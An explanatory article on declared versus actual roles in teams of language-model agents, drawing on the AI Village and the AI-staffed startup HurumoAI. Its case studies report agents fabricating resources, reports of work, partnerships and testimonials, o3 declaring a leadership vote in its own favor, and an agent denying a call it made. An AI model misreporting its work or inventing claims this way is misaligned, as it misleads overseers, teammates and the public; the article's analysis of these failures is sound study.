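# Declared roles and actual work in teams of language-model agents

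## What it means for an agent to have a role

A language-model agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that runs in a loop with tools that let it take actions such as sending email, editing files, running code or operating a web browser. Developers first ran agents singly and now also run them in teams, in which several agents pursue one goal, talk in a shared chat and pass work to one another. Members of these teams often have roles. A developer may write "you are the CTO" into an agent's instructions, an agent may tell the others that it will take care of testing, or a researcher who reads the transcripts afterwards may call one agent the leader. An agent's words and its actions are separate outputs, so none of these roles shows which agent did which work.

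### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies prompts, tools, memory and turns. The prompt is everything the model receives before its next output: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the recent history of the work and, in a team, recent messages from the other agents.

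A tool is an operation that the scaffold can perform, such as sending an email. To use it, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured output that contains the tool's name and its inputs (for an email, the address, subject line and body). The scaffold reads the call, performs the operation and puts the result into the next prompt. Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers building on Claude models, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model can't send an email without a tool, though it can describe sending one. A turn is one round trip from the model's output, through the tool's operation, to the returned result. A long task can take dozens of turns.

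Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the output in a single turn may contain text, tool calls or both. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation contains the sentence "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you," followed by a call to a weather tool. Without the call, a reader would have seen the same promise, but no one would have looked up the weather. In the loop that Anthropic describes, a response with no tool call also ends the run, and the scaffold delivers the text as the final result. If an agent writes "I'll email the venue now" and attaches no call, the run ends with the email unsent, and the agent gets no next turn unless somebody starts one. A model can also produce tool calls with no accompanying text, and so do work that it hasn't announced.

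Team chats blur this a little, because posting a message may itself be a tool call. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes an open experiment in which agents with their own computers pursue goals over weeks. These agents choose between sending a group chat message and clicking a mouse from the same list of actions. An announcement therefore appears in the action log, the record of what the agent did with its tools, along with its other actions. But the call only adds a sentence to the other agents' prompts. Sending the email takes another call in a later turn, and nothing in the basic loop connects that call to the announcement.

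Limited memory weakens the tie further. Between outputs, a model retains only what the scaffold puts back into the prompt, and the context window limits the prompt's length. Agents that run for a long time therefore work from summaries. When the window is nearly full, the loop in Anthropic's guide replaces older messages with a summary, and the guide warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive. Other scaffolds have the agent write its own notes; in Binksmith's account, a new session starts from the notes after about 40 actions. If the notes omit a promise, the agent that made it has no record of it to act on. A summary can also make a claim seem more certain than it should. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes notes that record an issue as resolved, which later sessions inherit without the appropriate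 doubt.

### Four senses of "role"

The word "role" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to software. Some sociologists use it for a position in a group, others for the behavior typical of people in that position, and others for shared expectations about that behavior. The encyclopedia article *Role Theory* warns that this confuses unwary readers. For agents, it helps to separate four senses, each with its own kind of evidence.

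Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have to fill forty seats at a public lecture. The developer's prompt for A contains the line "You are the communications lead." A posts in the chat, "I will handle outreach." That afternoon, A compiles a spreadsheet of twenty-five local clubs and drafts an invitation. B, which has announced nothing, emails all twenty-five clubs. That evening, someone reads the chat and describes A as the team's outreach specialist.

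A's *assigned role* is communications lead. An assigned role is one that a person or a program gives an agent, usually in its prompt. The prompt is evidence of the assigned role and of what the developer wanted, but not of what A then did.

An agent's *declared role* is the role it says it has or will take on. Based on its message, A's declared role is outreach. A declared role can differ from an assigned one. A communications lead might also deal with the press or write the lecture's web page, but A mentions only outreach. Agents can also declare roles when no one has assigned them any.

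An agent's *enacted role* is the pattern of work shown by its action log and its artifacts, which are products that exist outside the conversation, such as a sent email, a file or merged code. On that evidence, A did research and drafting, and B did the outreach. The biologist Deborah Gordon makes the same distinction for ants in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects* (2015). "An ant is a forager when it forages," she writes, and she is a professor when she does what professors do, except that she also says she is a professor when asked. Like Gordon, language-model agents can state a role, and they can do so whether or not they do the work.

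An *attributed role* is one that an observer ascribes to an agent, such as "outreach specialist" for A. The evidence for it is an annotation, which may be a researcher's code, a journalist's description, or a category chosen by a labelling model (a language model that reads logs and sorts agents or actions into types). An annotation's reliability depends on what the annotator looked at. The reader in the example saw only the chat, and so only repeated A's announcement. Someone with access to the sent mail would have given the label to B.

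Social psychologists have often defined enactment more broadly. Sarbin and Turner's *Role* defines it as what observers record the occupant of a position "does and says". Including speech makes sense for people, since speaking like a clergyman is a fair part of being one. But a language model can produce talk that fits a role more easily than almost any other output, so there is good reason to leave such talk out of the enacted role. The exception is a role whose work consists of talk. A coordinator splits up tasks and settles conflicts by sending messages, and the test is whether the other agents' actions changed afterwards.

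### How words and work come apart

"I will handle outreach" is hard to hold anyone to. It names no recipients, no number and no deadline. A commitment is narrower, a promise of a specific piece of work, definite enough for someone to check whether it was done. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as

c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩

where agent A owes the creditor y (the party to whom A made the promise) the action α once the condition φ holds. If A had told C, "Once your registration page is up, I'll email the twenty-five clubs on the list," then C would be the creditor, the page the condition and the emails the action. To check such a promise, Wei and colleagues look for a call to the promised tool with the promised inputs after the condition has come true. For the vaguer sentence there is no particular call to look for, although a log with no outreach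 in it at all would still count against A.

The formula also rules out some false alarms. If C's page never goes up, A owes nothing yet. If C writes "don't bother with the clubs", C has released A, and A's sent folder should be empty. According to Wei and colleagues, only the creditor, or someone authorized by the creditor or the operator's policy, can release an agent, so the same words from B would not normally cancel the promise.

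With those cases set aside, there are five ways in which words and work can differ.

| Mismatch | In the chat | In the log and the artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Promise never started | A: "I'll email the clubs." | A makes no call to the email tool |
| Work started but not finished | A: "I'll email the clubs." | A sends six emails of twenty-five, then turns to something else |
| Work reported as done that was not | A: "All twenty-five invitations are out." | Twenty-five drafts, six sent emails |
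| Work done by another agent | A: "I'll email the clubs." | B sends the twenty-five emails |
| Work done by an agent that never claimed it | Nothing from B | B sends the twenty-five emails |

Agents sometimes fail to start or finish what they promised for reasons other than neglect. A scaffold may require permission for certain tools, and when it refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. Anthropic notes that the model will then typically try another approach or report that it could not proceed. A run can also reach a limit on turns or spending while the agent is still working, for example when it has sent six of the emails it promised and is writing the seventh. A count of unkept promises doesn't distinguish these cases from those in which the agent simply moved on. If a promise has no deadline, it may also be counted as unfinished only because the log ends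 too early.

A false report of completion does more damage than silence, since it enters the other agents' prompts and perhaps their notes, and they stop looking for the unfinished work. Older work on human cooperation allows for this problem. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a four-step loop, which Flores called the "conversation for action": one party requests, the other promises, the other delivers, and the first accepts. The loop closes only when the requester accepts. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar rule into software. A commitment passes through states such as requested, agreed and executing, and an agent's report that it has finished does not discharge it. The agent that delegated the work must first check the evidence against a completion criterion. An ordinary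 group chat has no such step, so agents tend to treat a report of "done" as final.

An agent can also make a false report without intending to deceive. For example, an email tool may return a success message for an email that later bounces. The log then matches the agent's report, and only the artifact, or its absence from anyone's inbox, contradicts it, so both are worth checking.

Work by another agent is the most ambiguous of the five. If A asked B to send the emails, A delegated the work. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, a delegating agent stays responsible for monitoring the work and stepping in if it fails. If A did that, it enacted a fairly useful coordinating role. But B may have sent the emails without being asked, either because it never read A's message or because it read the message and then saw no emails going out. The clubs receive the same invitations in each case, so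 an observer who judges by the result alone will credit A with keeping its promise even when it did not.

In this example, B's unclaimed work and the unkept promise are the same event, but unclaimed work can also occur where nobody promised anything. To find it, an observer has to start with the artifacts and trace each one back to the agent that made it, because starting with the announcements and looking for matching actions will miss it.

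### What a division of labor requires

Agents have a division of labor when different agents do different parts of the work, the split lasts, and the group's result depends on it. Giving three agents three titles is not enough to meet this definition. Biologists have argued over each element of it, and their disagreements apply quite well to language-model agents.

In *Mutualism and division of labour*, Fewell and Bronstein (2025) require different individuals to specialize non-randomly in different tasks. They treat this specialization as a matter of degree, which an observer can measure. Small teams can easily appear specialized by chance. If three agents each picked one of three tasks at random, they would all pick different tasks 22% of the time (6 of 27 combinations). Seeing A draft, B email and C build a web page once is therefore weak evidence of specialization. If rounds were independent,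 the same three-way split would occur by chance in five consecutive rounds about once in 2.4 million tries. The rounds are not quite independent, because today's prompt includes yesterday's notes, but a split sustained by memory still counts as specialization.

Researchers disagree about how long a worker must stick to a task for it to count as division of labor. Fewell and Bronstein include a bee that collects pollen for a while and nectar later. Gordon would drop the phrase "division of labor" for social insects altogether, because there is little evidence that individual workers specialize persistently. Ants move between tasks as conditions change, and any of them can replace another. She prefers "task allocation", which leaves open whether the cause lies in the individual or in its situation. For example, an agent that emails clubs on Monday and again on Tuesday may do so only because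 the list is open in its browser. The definition above requires persistence for agents, as Gordon does for insects, so a split that is neat for an hour but dissolves whenever the agents get a new task is task allocation.

Agents must also do different kinds of work to have different roles. If A and B each email half the clubs, they finish sooner by working in parallel, but as Gordon points out, parallel work needs no specialists.

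Dependence on the split is the hardest part to establish. Taborsky, Fewell and colleagues (2025), in *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution*, describe specialization together with exchange, so that individuals come to rely on one another's functions. In the lecture team, B's emails would use A's list and link to C's page, and the seats would stay empty if any of the three stopped. Zhang, Claessen and Rozen (2016), in *Understanding Microbial Divisions of Labor*, also require that the split make the group better off. Fewell and Bronstein do not, since they hold that a division of labor can exist without helping anybody. The definition used for agents falls between the two, requiring that the result change when the split does, for better or worse. Testing this takes a comparison, for instance with the same agents after they swap tasks or with a team that has no fixed tasks. Zhang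 and colleagues found that experiments had met their stricter standard in only a handful of microbial cases, although biologists often assume that a division of labor is present.

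## The AI Village: what agents announced and what the logs show

AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village as an open experiment on the live internet since April 2, 2025. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google account for email and documents, and access to a group chat. The organizers post a goal in the chat, such as running an event or selling merchandise, and then mostly watch. Binksmith says they usually send a kickoff message and perhaps one to four steering messages a week. Until July 2026 the organizers rarely assigned roles, so nearly every role in the early record is one that an agent declared or that an observer attributed to it.

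The experiment began with four agents running for two hours each weekday. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), counts 19 models and 16 goals from April to December 2025. By August 2026, according to Kozobarich, 27 agents were running for eight hours a day. The agents are named after their models. OpenAI makes o3 and the GPT models, Anthropic makes the Claude models (Sonnet, Opus, Haiku and Fable), and Google makes the Gemini models.

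AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* stores about 123,000 chat messages in one table and about 1.14 million computer turns in another. Most of the computer turns can be traced to a screenshot. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's narration "as a claim, not ground truth". The dataset also contains summaries written by language models, like those on the Village's public timeline. These models do not have access to the contents of the computer sessions, so their summaries can repeat an agent's false report as fact.

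This happened with a goal from July 2025, when the agents had to design a benchmark and then test themselves on it. According to the summary on AI Digest's timeline, Claude Opus 4 raced through more than 50 benchmark tests. That was Opus 4's own figure, and Tekofsky reports that it had done only a fraction of them. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025), Opus 4 kept up the pace by writing descriptions of documents instead of doing the work, building interfaces with no working functions, and reporting success and features that did not exist. For many of the 2026 goals, the main published account is a summary written by a model, and its details deserve less trust than those in the organizers' own posts.

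### The venue and the mailing list

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. o3 took on the venue search and began with a budget it had made up. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 then sent one email to a venue in 26 days. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent three, and Opus 4, which joined about a week into the goal, sent four. Sonnet 3.7 negotiated with one venue before learning that the price was $7,500.

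o3 did some venue research that the email count leaves out. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline entry by Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes o3 searching the San Francisco parks department's web pages for free spaces and finding a hall with 280 seats that required an application 30 days ahead. But the two agents that had not taken on the job sent seven of the eight emails.

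When a library in Oakland didn't reply, the agents decided to telephone, though none of them had a voice tool. Opus 4 recognized that it couldn't call, and Sonnet 3.7 emailed the organizers to ask for a human caller. o3 falsely announced that it had a phone and that the team could rely on it. A viewer in the chat pointed out that the library took bookings online. By day 20 the organizers had told the agents to give up on venues and pick a park, and o3 promptly chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, which settled the location.

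o3 also acted as the group's leader during these weeks. Viewers, who could still write in the chat at that time, urged the agents to hold an election. As Tekofsky tells it, Sonnet 3.7 voted for o3, Opus 4 voted against it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the vote because it was busy in a computer session. o3 concluded that it should stay on by default. Viewers then pushed for a public poll, and o3 announced a result in its own favor without looking at the count. Sonnet 3.7 did look and found 9 of 13 votes against o3, which then gave up the position.

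The false claim that wasted the most time that year came soon afterwards. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which did not exist, and told Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet 3.7 thought it was being told to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name, which seemed to confirm that the list existed. All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents, while people in the chat repeatedly told them that there were none. Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox but found only the addresses of the agents and the help desk. An organizer finally explained that one agent had hallucinated the list "and then you all recorded it to your memory." Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours, about a sixth of the 48 hours that the timeline lists for the whole goal.

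The event took place anyway, on June 18, with 23 guests. GPT-4.1 had written the story in the first hours. Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides, built the sign-up form and fixed it when someone reported it broken. It also publicized the date on Twitter and found a human host there. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the best illustrations, but most of them stayed on its hard drive. In the chat, o3 claimed the venue, the phone and the leadership.

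### Outreach that mostly reached nobody

Sonnet 3.7's reports were not always accurate either. In the summer of 2025, each agent opened its own merchandise store and competed for the highest profit. Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up Instagram and Google landing pages for its store. A fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened. The other agents had no particular reason to check Sonnet 3.7's marketing, since they were competing with it.

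A larger case began in October, when the goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Opus 4.1 built a web tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and four Claude agents tried to promote it by emailing charities. In November the goal changed to creating a popular daily puzzle game, and the same agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In two weeks of outreach they tried to send about 300 emails, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The log shows the agents writing and sending emails, as they had said they would, so the failure is visible only in whether the emails arrived.

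In the emails, the agents also claimed a partnership that did not exist. One charity, Heifer International, had answered, and it had rejected the tool in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, which gave them "social proof". According to Tekofsky, Sonnet 4.5 then wrote to another charity that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, though o3 had run that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1, which had received a rejection itself, later described it as "deploying globally". Kozobarich quotes an email claiming that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

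The emails about the puzzle game also became inaccurate, though no misread reply caused it. Most of the agents were accurate at first and began making false claims after five to ten emails. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from such teachers and invented usage figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, while GPT-5 sent seven that contained false endorsements. The Claude agents began making false claims after about seven emails, so Gemini's record is little evidence that it would have stayed truthful over a hundred.

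The organizers responded by telling the agents not to send unsolicited messages. They later required agents to get a human's approval of the recipient and text before contacting a stranger. This rule guards the public against false claims, but it doesn't cover what the agents tell one another.

### Work that matched the words but not the goal

During the benchmark goal, o3 put itself in charge of the master tracking document and recorded everyone's progress instead of doing the tests. Tekofsky's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* (2025) describes o3 spending weeks adding hundreds of rows to spreadsheets while the other agents designed an exhibition or wrote code. According to the timeline, o3 spent an entire week of a games competition searching its browser history for a lost spreadsheet.

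Unlike in the venue search, the declared role here matched the work. o3 declared itself the record-keeper and then kept records, but neither the role nor the work matched the goal the organizers had set. A check that only compares promises with actions would pass o3, although it contributed almost nothing to the result. GPT-5 later fell into the same habit. The organizers eventually removed o3 from the Village after it had repeatedly spread false information for months.

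Sonnet 4.5, which joined in September 2025, had trouble with both. Kozobarich reports a stretch of short, technically broken sessions in which it repeatedly promised to make progress, then quit 80 minutes before the end of the day. The promise named no specific product, so observers could disagree about whether a session kept it, but not about when the agent stopped. Sonnet 4.5 returned to work only after several of the automatic messages that the organizers added to prod idle agents. In 2026 its individual goal was to gain Twitter followers, but after some weeks it noticed in its notes that it had been building up its newsletter instead. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a profile written by another Claude model, gives its follower count as 190 at the start and 254 at the end.

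### False reports and the question of intent

The organizers tried to find out how much of this was deliberate deception. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Village keeps summaries of that reasoning. Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 of these summaries and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so, for instance by reporting a made-up web address or an action it had never taken. Three months earlier, Tekofsky had written that the team had not noticed any such cases, so they are evidently easy to miss without a systematic search.

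Sixty-four in 109,000, or about one in 1,700, is best read as a minimum for openly stated intent to deceive. It does not measure how often the agents lied. Many of the summaries must concern clicking and typing, where there was nothing to lie about. A model can also mislead without writing down that it means to, and a summary can leave out what the full reasoning contained. Together with the outreach campaign, the figure suggests that little of what went wrong involved stated intent. Most of the 300 emails contained falsehoods, but Tekofsky found no declared plan to deceive when she examined the Claude agents' reasoning behind them.

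A false report can also arise without such a plan, through the Village's memory system. When an agent's notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. In one test, Tekofsky's team gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account. o3 got stuck and proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. If an agent later shortens its notes and keeps such a name but drops the remark that it was invented, the name will look like a fact in the next session. When the team compared the agents, it found that only o3 made a habit of this. The same thing may have happened with the 93 contacts, although nobody has traced that list to a particular note.

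Rewriting a note can distort it as well as shorten it. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that agents on a social network for AI were repeating themselves, and it marked some threads to avoid. According to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, the next compression of its memory turned this observation into a "full-blown sanity concern."

Opus 4.1's memory shows that forgetting isn't necessary either. The agent received its memory file with every prompt, and the file contained both Heifer's rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof. It wrote emails that fit the claim. Before Sonnet 3.7 invented usage figures for the puzzle game in an email, its reasoning consisted of a note that such figures would "demonstrate relevance", with nothing about whether they were true.

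### The organizers' personality sketches

By September 2025, the organizers felt they knew their agents. Tekofsky described the OpenAI models as "mildly confused spreadsheet enthusiasts", the Anthropic models as "earnest and agreeable work horses", and Gemini 2.5 Pro as a tortured artist constantly struggling with its computer. These attributed roles are better founded than most, because the organizers had watched the agents for hundreds of hours and could see their screens.

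Even so, each sketch rests on one instance of a model with one continuous memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed buttons, recorded the misses as software bugs, and then treated its own notes as evidence that the software was full of bugs, which the next miss seemed to confirm. Tekofsky imagines a memory with 37 such entries and a single line in which a human explains that the interface is fine. Gemini spent two weeks convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the same model would have done the same, and says that the setup makes it impossible to separate the model's own tendencies from those its accumulated memory produced. The test with the empty memory separates them only for o3's habit of using placeholders.

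The sketches also changed when the organizers looked at a different part of the record. In September GPT-5 seemed free of o3's failings, but by the following February Tekofsky was calling both models "notorious" for neglecting their goals. Sonnet 3.7 had seemed the most truthful agent in the Village until she read its emails. She then named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent, partly because of its seven accurate emails, although its reports of broken software had led the other agents to doubt their own machines.

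A game in March 2026 allowed a rare test of such labels because dice assigned the true roles. Twelve agents built a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without being caught. Tekofsky reports in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* that GPT-5.1 drew the role on the first day and planned to write the team's egg detector as cover, but never carried out the sabotage. Sonnet 4.6 drew the role and refused it. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and found the word "egg" in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. The other agents unanimously voted out GPT-5, which had never been a saboteur. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 hid egg references that nobody found.

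### What the agents achieved, and the goals of 2026

Tekofsky calls the events of 2025 "existence proofs", meaning they show what agents can do in at least one setting, and warns against reading them as measurements. Besides the single instance of each model, she points to the general-purpose scaffold, which may hold agents back on specialized tasks, and to early models' clumsiness with a mouse. Strong agents also lost time to the errors of weaker ones. Nobody counted the promises agents kept in 2025, and the organizers' posts describe the striking episodes, so they are less likely to include an agent that said it would fix a form and then did.

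The achievements, too, show only that such results are possible. Besides the event and an earlier charity fundraiser, the agents earned about $200 from merchandise, recruited 39 people for an experiment they designed (which lacked a control condition), and built a working benefits screener and puzzle game. One agent, Opus 4.5, gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. The models that arrived late in the year were clearly better. By the time of Tekofsky's review, GPT-5.2 had not invented resources or retreated into spreadsheets as o3 had. In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Sonnet 3.7 played 8.

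The group's results may not have depended on how the agents split the work. AI Digest ran a few experiments in which a single agent pursued one of the Village's goals, and it typically did about as well as the whole Village. If that holds up, agents worked side by side on most of the 2025 goals without dividing the labor in the strict sense, whatever they said in the chat about who was responsible for what.

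A second event, in June 2026, allows a rough comparison with the first. According to the summary on AI Digest's timeline, the agents divided up the preparations and mostly did the tasks they had claimed. Gemini 3.5 Flash said it would clear the test entries from a public message wall before the doors opened, and half an hour before opening it ran a script that hid all twelve. Two spam messages remained. Gemini 3.5 Flash had paused by then, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not been working on the event, removed them. The failures differed from those of 2025. Several times that day two agents did the same job, such as writing a one-page guide for the helpers. Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its opening cue because it was rewriting its memory, and Kimi K2.6 did not respond when its turns came. Fifteen of the more than 70 people who had signed up attended, fewer than in 2025. A human organizer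 had offered two venues on the first day and signed the rental agreement, so the agents did not face the task that o3 had failed at.

That same month, the Village had an agent with a real title, that of leader. A group of agents had produced it by giving Kimi K2.6 further training on only 22 examples, and the organizers then set the goal "Follow your leader!" The leader proposed a dashboard of Village statistics and assigned a module to each agent. According to AI Digest's summary, three of them delivered working parts within forty minutes, and the team submitted more than 50 code changes over the week. Tekofsky's *AIs finetune their own leader* (2026) confirms that the dashboard worked and that the leader directed the others for 20 hours. The leader's messages changed what the others did, so it carried out the role as well as holding the title. However, the other agents had been told to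 follow it, and they might have obeyed almost any agent in that role.

The best candidate for a lasting division of labor came from the individual goals that the organizers assigned in July 2026. Opus 4.8's goal was to help all the other agents achieve theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a serial novel, and its tools for delivering the chapters kept failing. According to AI Digest's summary, Gemini wrote and Opus 4.8 published over four months, first the novel and later a book of more than 4,600 poems. They handed off the work through a shared code repository, whose description names both agents and their roles. Opus 4.8 noticed when Gemini's uploads went missing or arrived twice. The project probably depended on this split, but nobody has tried it without Opus 4.8.

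AI Digest now also publishes counts of how agents respond to one another's requests. According to its profile, Sonnet 4.5 received 93 requests, agreed to 89% and followed through on 82%. If both percentages refer to all 93 requests, it left about seven accepted requests undone; if the 82% refers only to accepted requests, it left about fifteen. Either way, it did most of what it agreed to do, a considerably better record than you would expect from the anecdotes about it.

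Claude Fable 5.1 joined the Village in September 2026 with the goal of writing a paper on AI safety, and chose to compare what agents said they had done with the command logs. It had Kimi K3 rate a sample of claims independently. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives their agreement as a kappa of about 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reports that the logs contradicted none of the sampled claims. The result is encouraging for those claims, but in mid-September DeepSeek-V3.2 reported posting seven comments to the maintainers of software projects, and Opus 4.8 checked and found none of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had gone on to give its own campaign a score of 98.2 after its command tool broke without an error message.

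## Job titles in two AI-run businesses: HurumoAI and Anthropic's shop

Agents in the AI Village mostly chose their own responsibilities. In two small businesses of the same period, people first gave agents job titles and then saw what the agents did. One was HurumoAI, a startup that the journalist Evan Ratliff began staffing with agents in June 2025 and documented in his podcast *Shell Game*. The other was a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the company put a "CEO" agent in charge of the agent that ran the shop.

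### How Ratliff built his staff

Ratliff started HurumoAI after technology executives began to predict billion-dollar companies with only one human in them. Its five agents were Kyle Law, the CEO; Megan Flores, head of sales and marketing; Ash, chief technology officer and chief product officer; Jennifer, head of HR and "chief happiness officer"; and Tyler, a sales associate. In Pioneers of AI's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff says he added Tyler because he liked the voice, and that Tyler mostly sat around because the company had nothing to sell.

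Creating an agent with a job title took little work. For Kyle, Ratliff picked a voice on a platform that makes voice agents for call centers and wrote a short prompt about a hard-working serial entrepreneur. Megan's prompt mentioned a technical background and a reputation in sales and marketing. Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025) includes a conversation between Ratliff and Megan ten minutes after he created the agent. Asked about her career, Megan describes eight years in the technology industry, beginning in product management.

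Giving the agents abilities took more work. Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher, connected several platforms so that each agent could use email, Slack, text messages, phone calls and video calls. The agents could also search the web and make spreadsheets and documents. Each agent's memory was a Google document that recorded everything it had said and done. Before they had these documents, agents could not carry information from an email to a phone call, and Megan once gave the company's name as DataSync after she and Ratliff had settled on HurumoAI. At first the CTO had no tool for building the company's app and could only suggest ideas for it.

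### The CTO's progress report

A couple of months in, Ash phoned Ratliff at lunch with an update on the app, SlothSurf. In the recording, which opens Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), Ash says that user testing finished the previous Friday with very positive feedback and that a colleague named Alex improved the app's performance on phones by about 40% in a day. Ash also says that the server side is solid after some repairs and that marketing materials from Sarah need review by Thursday.

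Ratliff objected that there had been no real user testing and that the app had no back end. The company also had no one named Alex or Sarah. The report included a date, a percentage and names, as a real one would, and an outside investor might well have believed it. Ratliff could tell it was false because almost nothing happened at HurumoAI unless he started it.

When Ratliff objected, Ash apologized, admitted it had no current information and offered to find some. It later sent another, unrequested apology by email. Ratliff had already tried prompting the agents to state only facts in their memories, but they kept inventing things. In an interview for Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimated, without having counted, that about 10 percent of what his agents told him was made up.

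The call came about partly because Ratliff, to make the agents more active, had set up calendar entries that prompted them to act and to check in with one another. Ash mistakenly believed that Ratliff had requested a one-minute summary. An agent in that position has a reason to report even if it has done no work.

### How an invention became a memory

According to Ratliff, Ash's memory document already included the fact that Alex and Sarah did not exist, but Ash failed to find it and made up details instead. Neither Ratliff nor Bohacek knew exactly which parts of these long documents an agent used in a given conversation.

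Details an agent invented could then get into its memory document. Ratliff gives Kyle's past as an example in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026). When he asked Kyle about itself, Kyle replied that it had gone to Stanford and worked at two startups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in the prompt. The system recorded the conversation in Kyle's memory document, as it did every conversation. The next time someone asked, Kyle found these details in the document and repeated them, which added another copy. By early 2026 Kyle had a settled life story, and the document ran to about 300 pages.

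Outsiders could start the same process. If someone wrote to Kyle as an old friend and mentioned a trip they had taken together, Kyle would say it remembered the trip, and the friendship would go into its memory. Ratliff found this very hard to prevent.

Ratliff traces the loop for Kyle's past but not for Ash's user testing. Ash had the same kind of memory, though, so its document would have recorded both the false report and Ratliff's objection, and a later search could have returned either one. The AI Village's agents sometimes dropped true information when they shortened their notes, whereas HurumoAI's agents kept their full notes, which held inventions and corrections without marking which was which.

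### What the agents accomplished

Ash's title stayed the same, but its work improved when Lindy AI, the platform on which Ratliff had built the agents, added coding to their skills. Ratliff then sent Ash a list of features from the staff meetings and a request drafted mostly by Bohacek. Within a couple of minutes, Ash returned code for the whole app. Ratliff tested and polished the code in Cursor, an AI coding program, and Bohacek helped put it online. Ratliff says Ash was "finally performing as CTO".

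SlothSurf is for people who are about to waste time on the internet. The user says what they were going to watch or read, an agent looks at it for them, and a summary arrives by email. Shell Game's *Launch* (2026), the last episode of the season, covers the release. A month later, Ratliff said that thousands of people used the app and that he had written none of its code.

The other agents did well at research and routine correspondence. Ratliff asked Kyle to find venture capitalists who had invested in AI and email each a targeted pitch, and Kyle could do this for hundreds of investors in about 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, and the pitches had raised no money by the time of the *Scientific American* interview. Kyle also posted on LinkedIn, where it imitated a startup founder convincingly and gathered more than 300 connections. LinkedIn's marketing department invited it to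 speak to over 500 employees by video, and the next day LinkedIn banned Kyle's account.

Jennifer handled most of the search for a human intern, which drew about 300 applicants in a few days. Ratliff had given Jennifer specific instructions for handling applicants' messages and follow-ups. Some applicants found the other agents' addresses on the company's website and wrote to them instead. Ash asked Jennifer how to proceed, as their titles would suggest. Kyle, which had no such instructions, told an applicant that she was a great fit and arranged an interview for Monday morning, but then phoned her at 9:30 on Sunday night and began the interview.

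The call cut off after 60 seconds because Ratliff had set a limit while testing something else. When the applicant emailed about it, Kyle replied, "That was not me," and promised her a conversation with a human. Kyle's prompt at the time included only its name, Kyle Law, and its role as CEO, not whether it was an AI. Here the action log would have shown work that Kyle denied doing, the reverse of Ash's report.

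### Triggers, limits and checks

The agents did nothing without a trigger, such as an email, a Slack message or a calendar entry. Ratliff compares them to employees who have every skill they need but stare into space until somebody walks by. When he began, he and Bohacek thought the agents might build the company by themselves within a week.

Stopping them was just as hard, because every message from one agent triggered the others. If Ratliff asked about their weekends, one would invent a hike, another would praise the trail, and the conversation could go on until the account ran out of credits. One such exchange, about a company offsite, ran to over 150 messages and used about $30 of credits. After Kyle let the app's name slip on the company's podcast, the agents filled Slack with offers to schedule a call about it.

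Ratliff's remedy was to limit the conversations. He told agents to comment only once or twice on a topic, and Bohacek wrote a script for meetings in which each agent had a fixed number of turns. If an agent exceeded its limit, the meeting ended.

The checks were also Ratliff's job. Megan once received a security alert because Ratliff had logged in to its email. On its own initiative, it contacted Kyle, and the two discussed the alert by phone and began telling everyone to change their passwords. A human employee would probably have asked around first and learned from Ratliff that he had logged in.

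The intern reported to Megan. Checking the intern's work was part of Megan's job as supervisor, but Megan did very little of it. When the intern said that something was finished, Megan replied approvingly and said it would take a look. If it couldn't find the work, it did not pursue it. The company got little social media work for what it paid. Ratliff does not claim to know the intern's motives, and he points out that the agents had told her things that were untrue and promised to send her things that never came.

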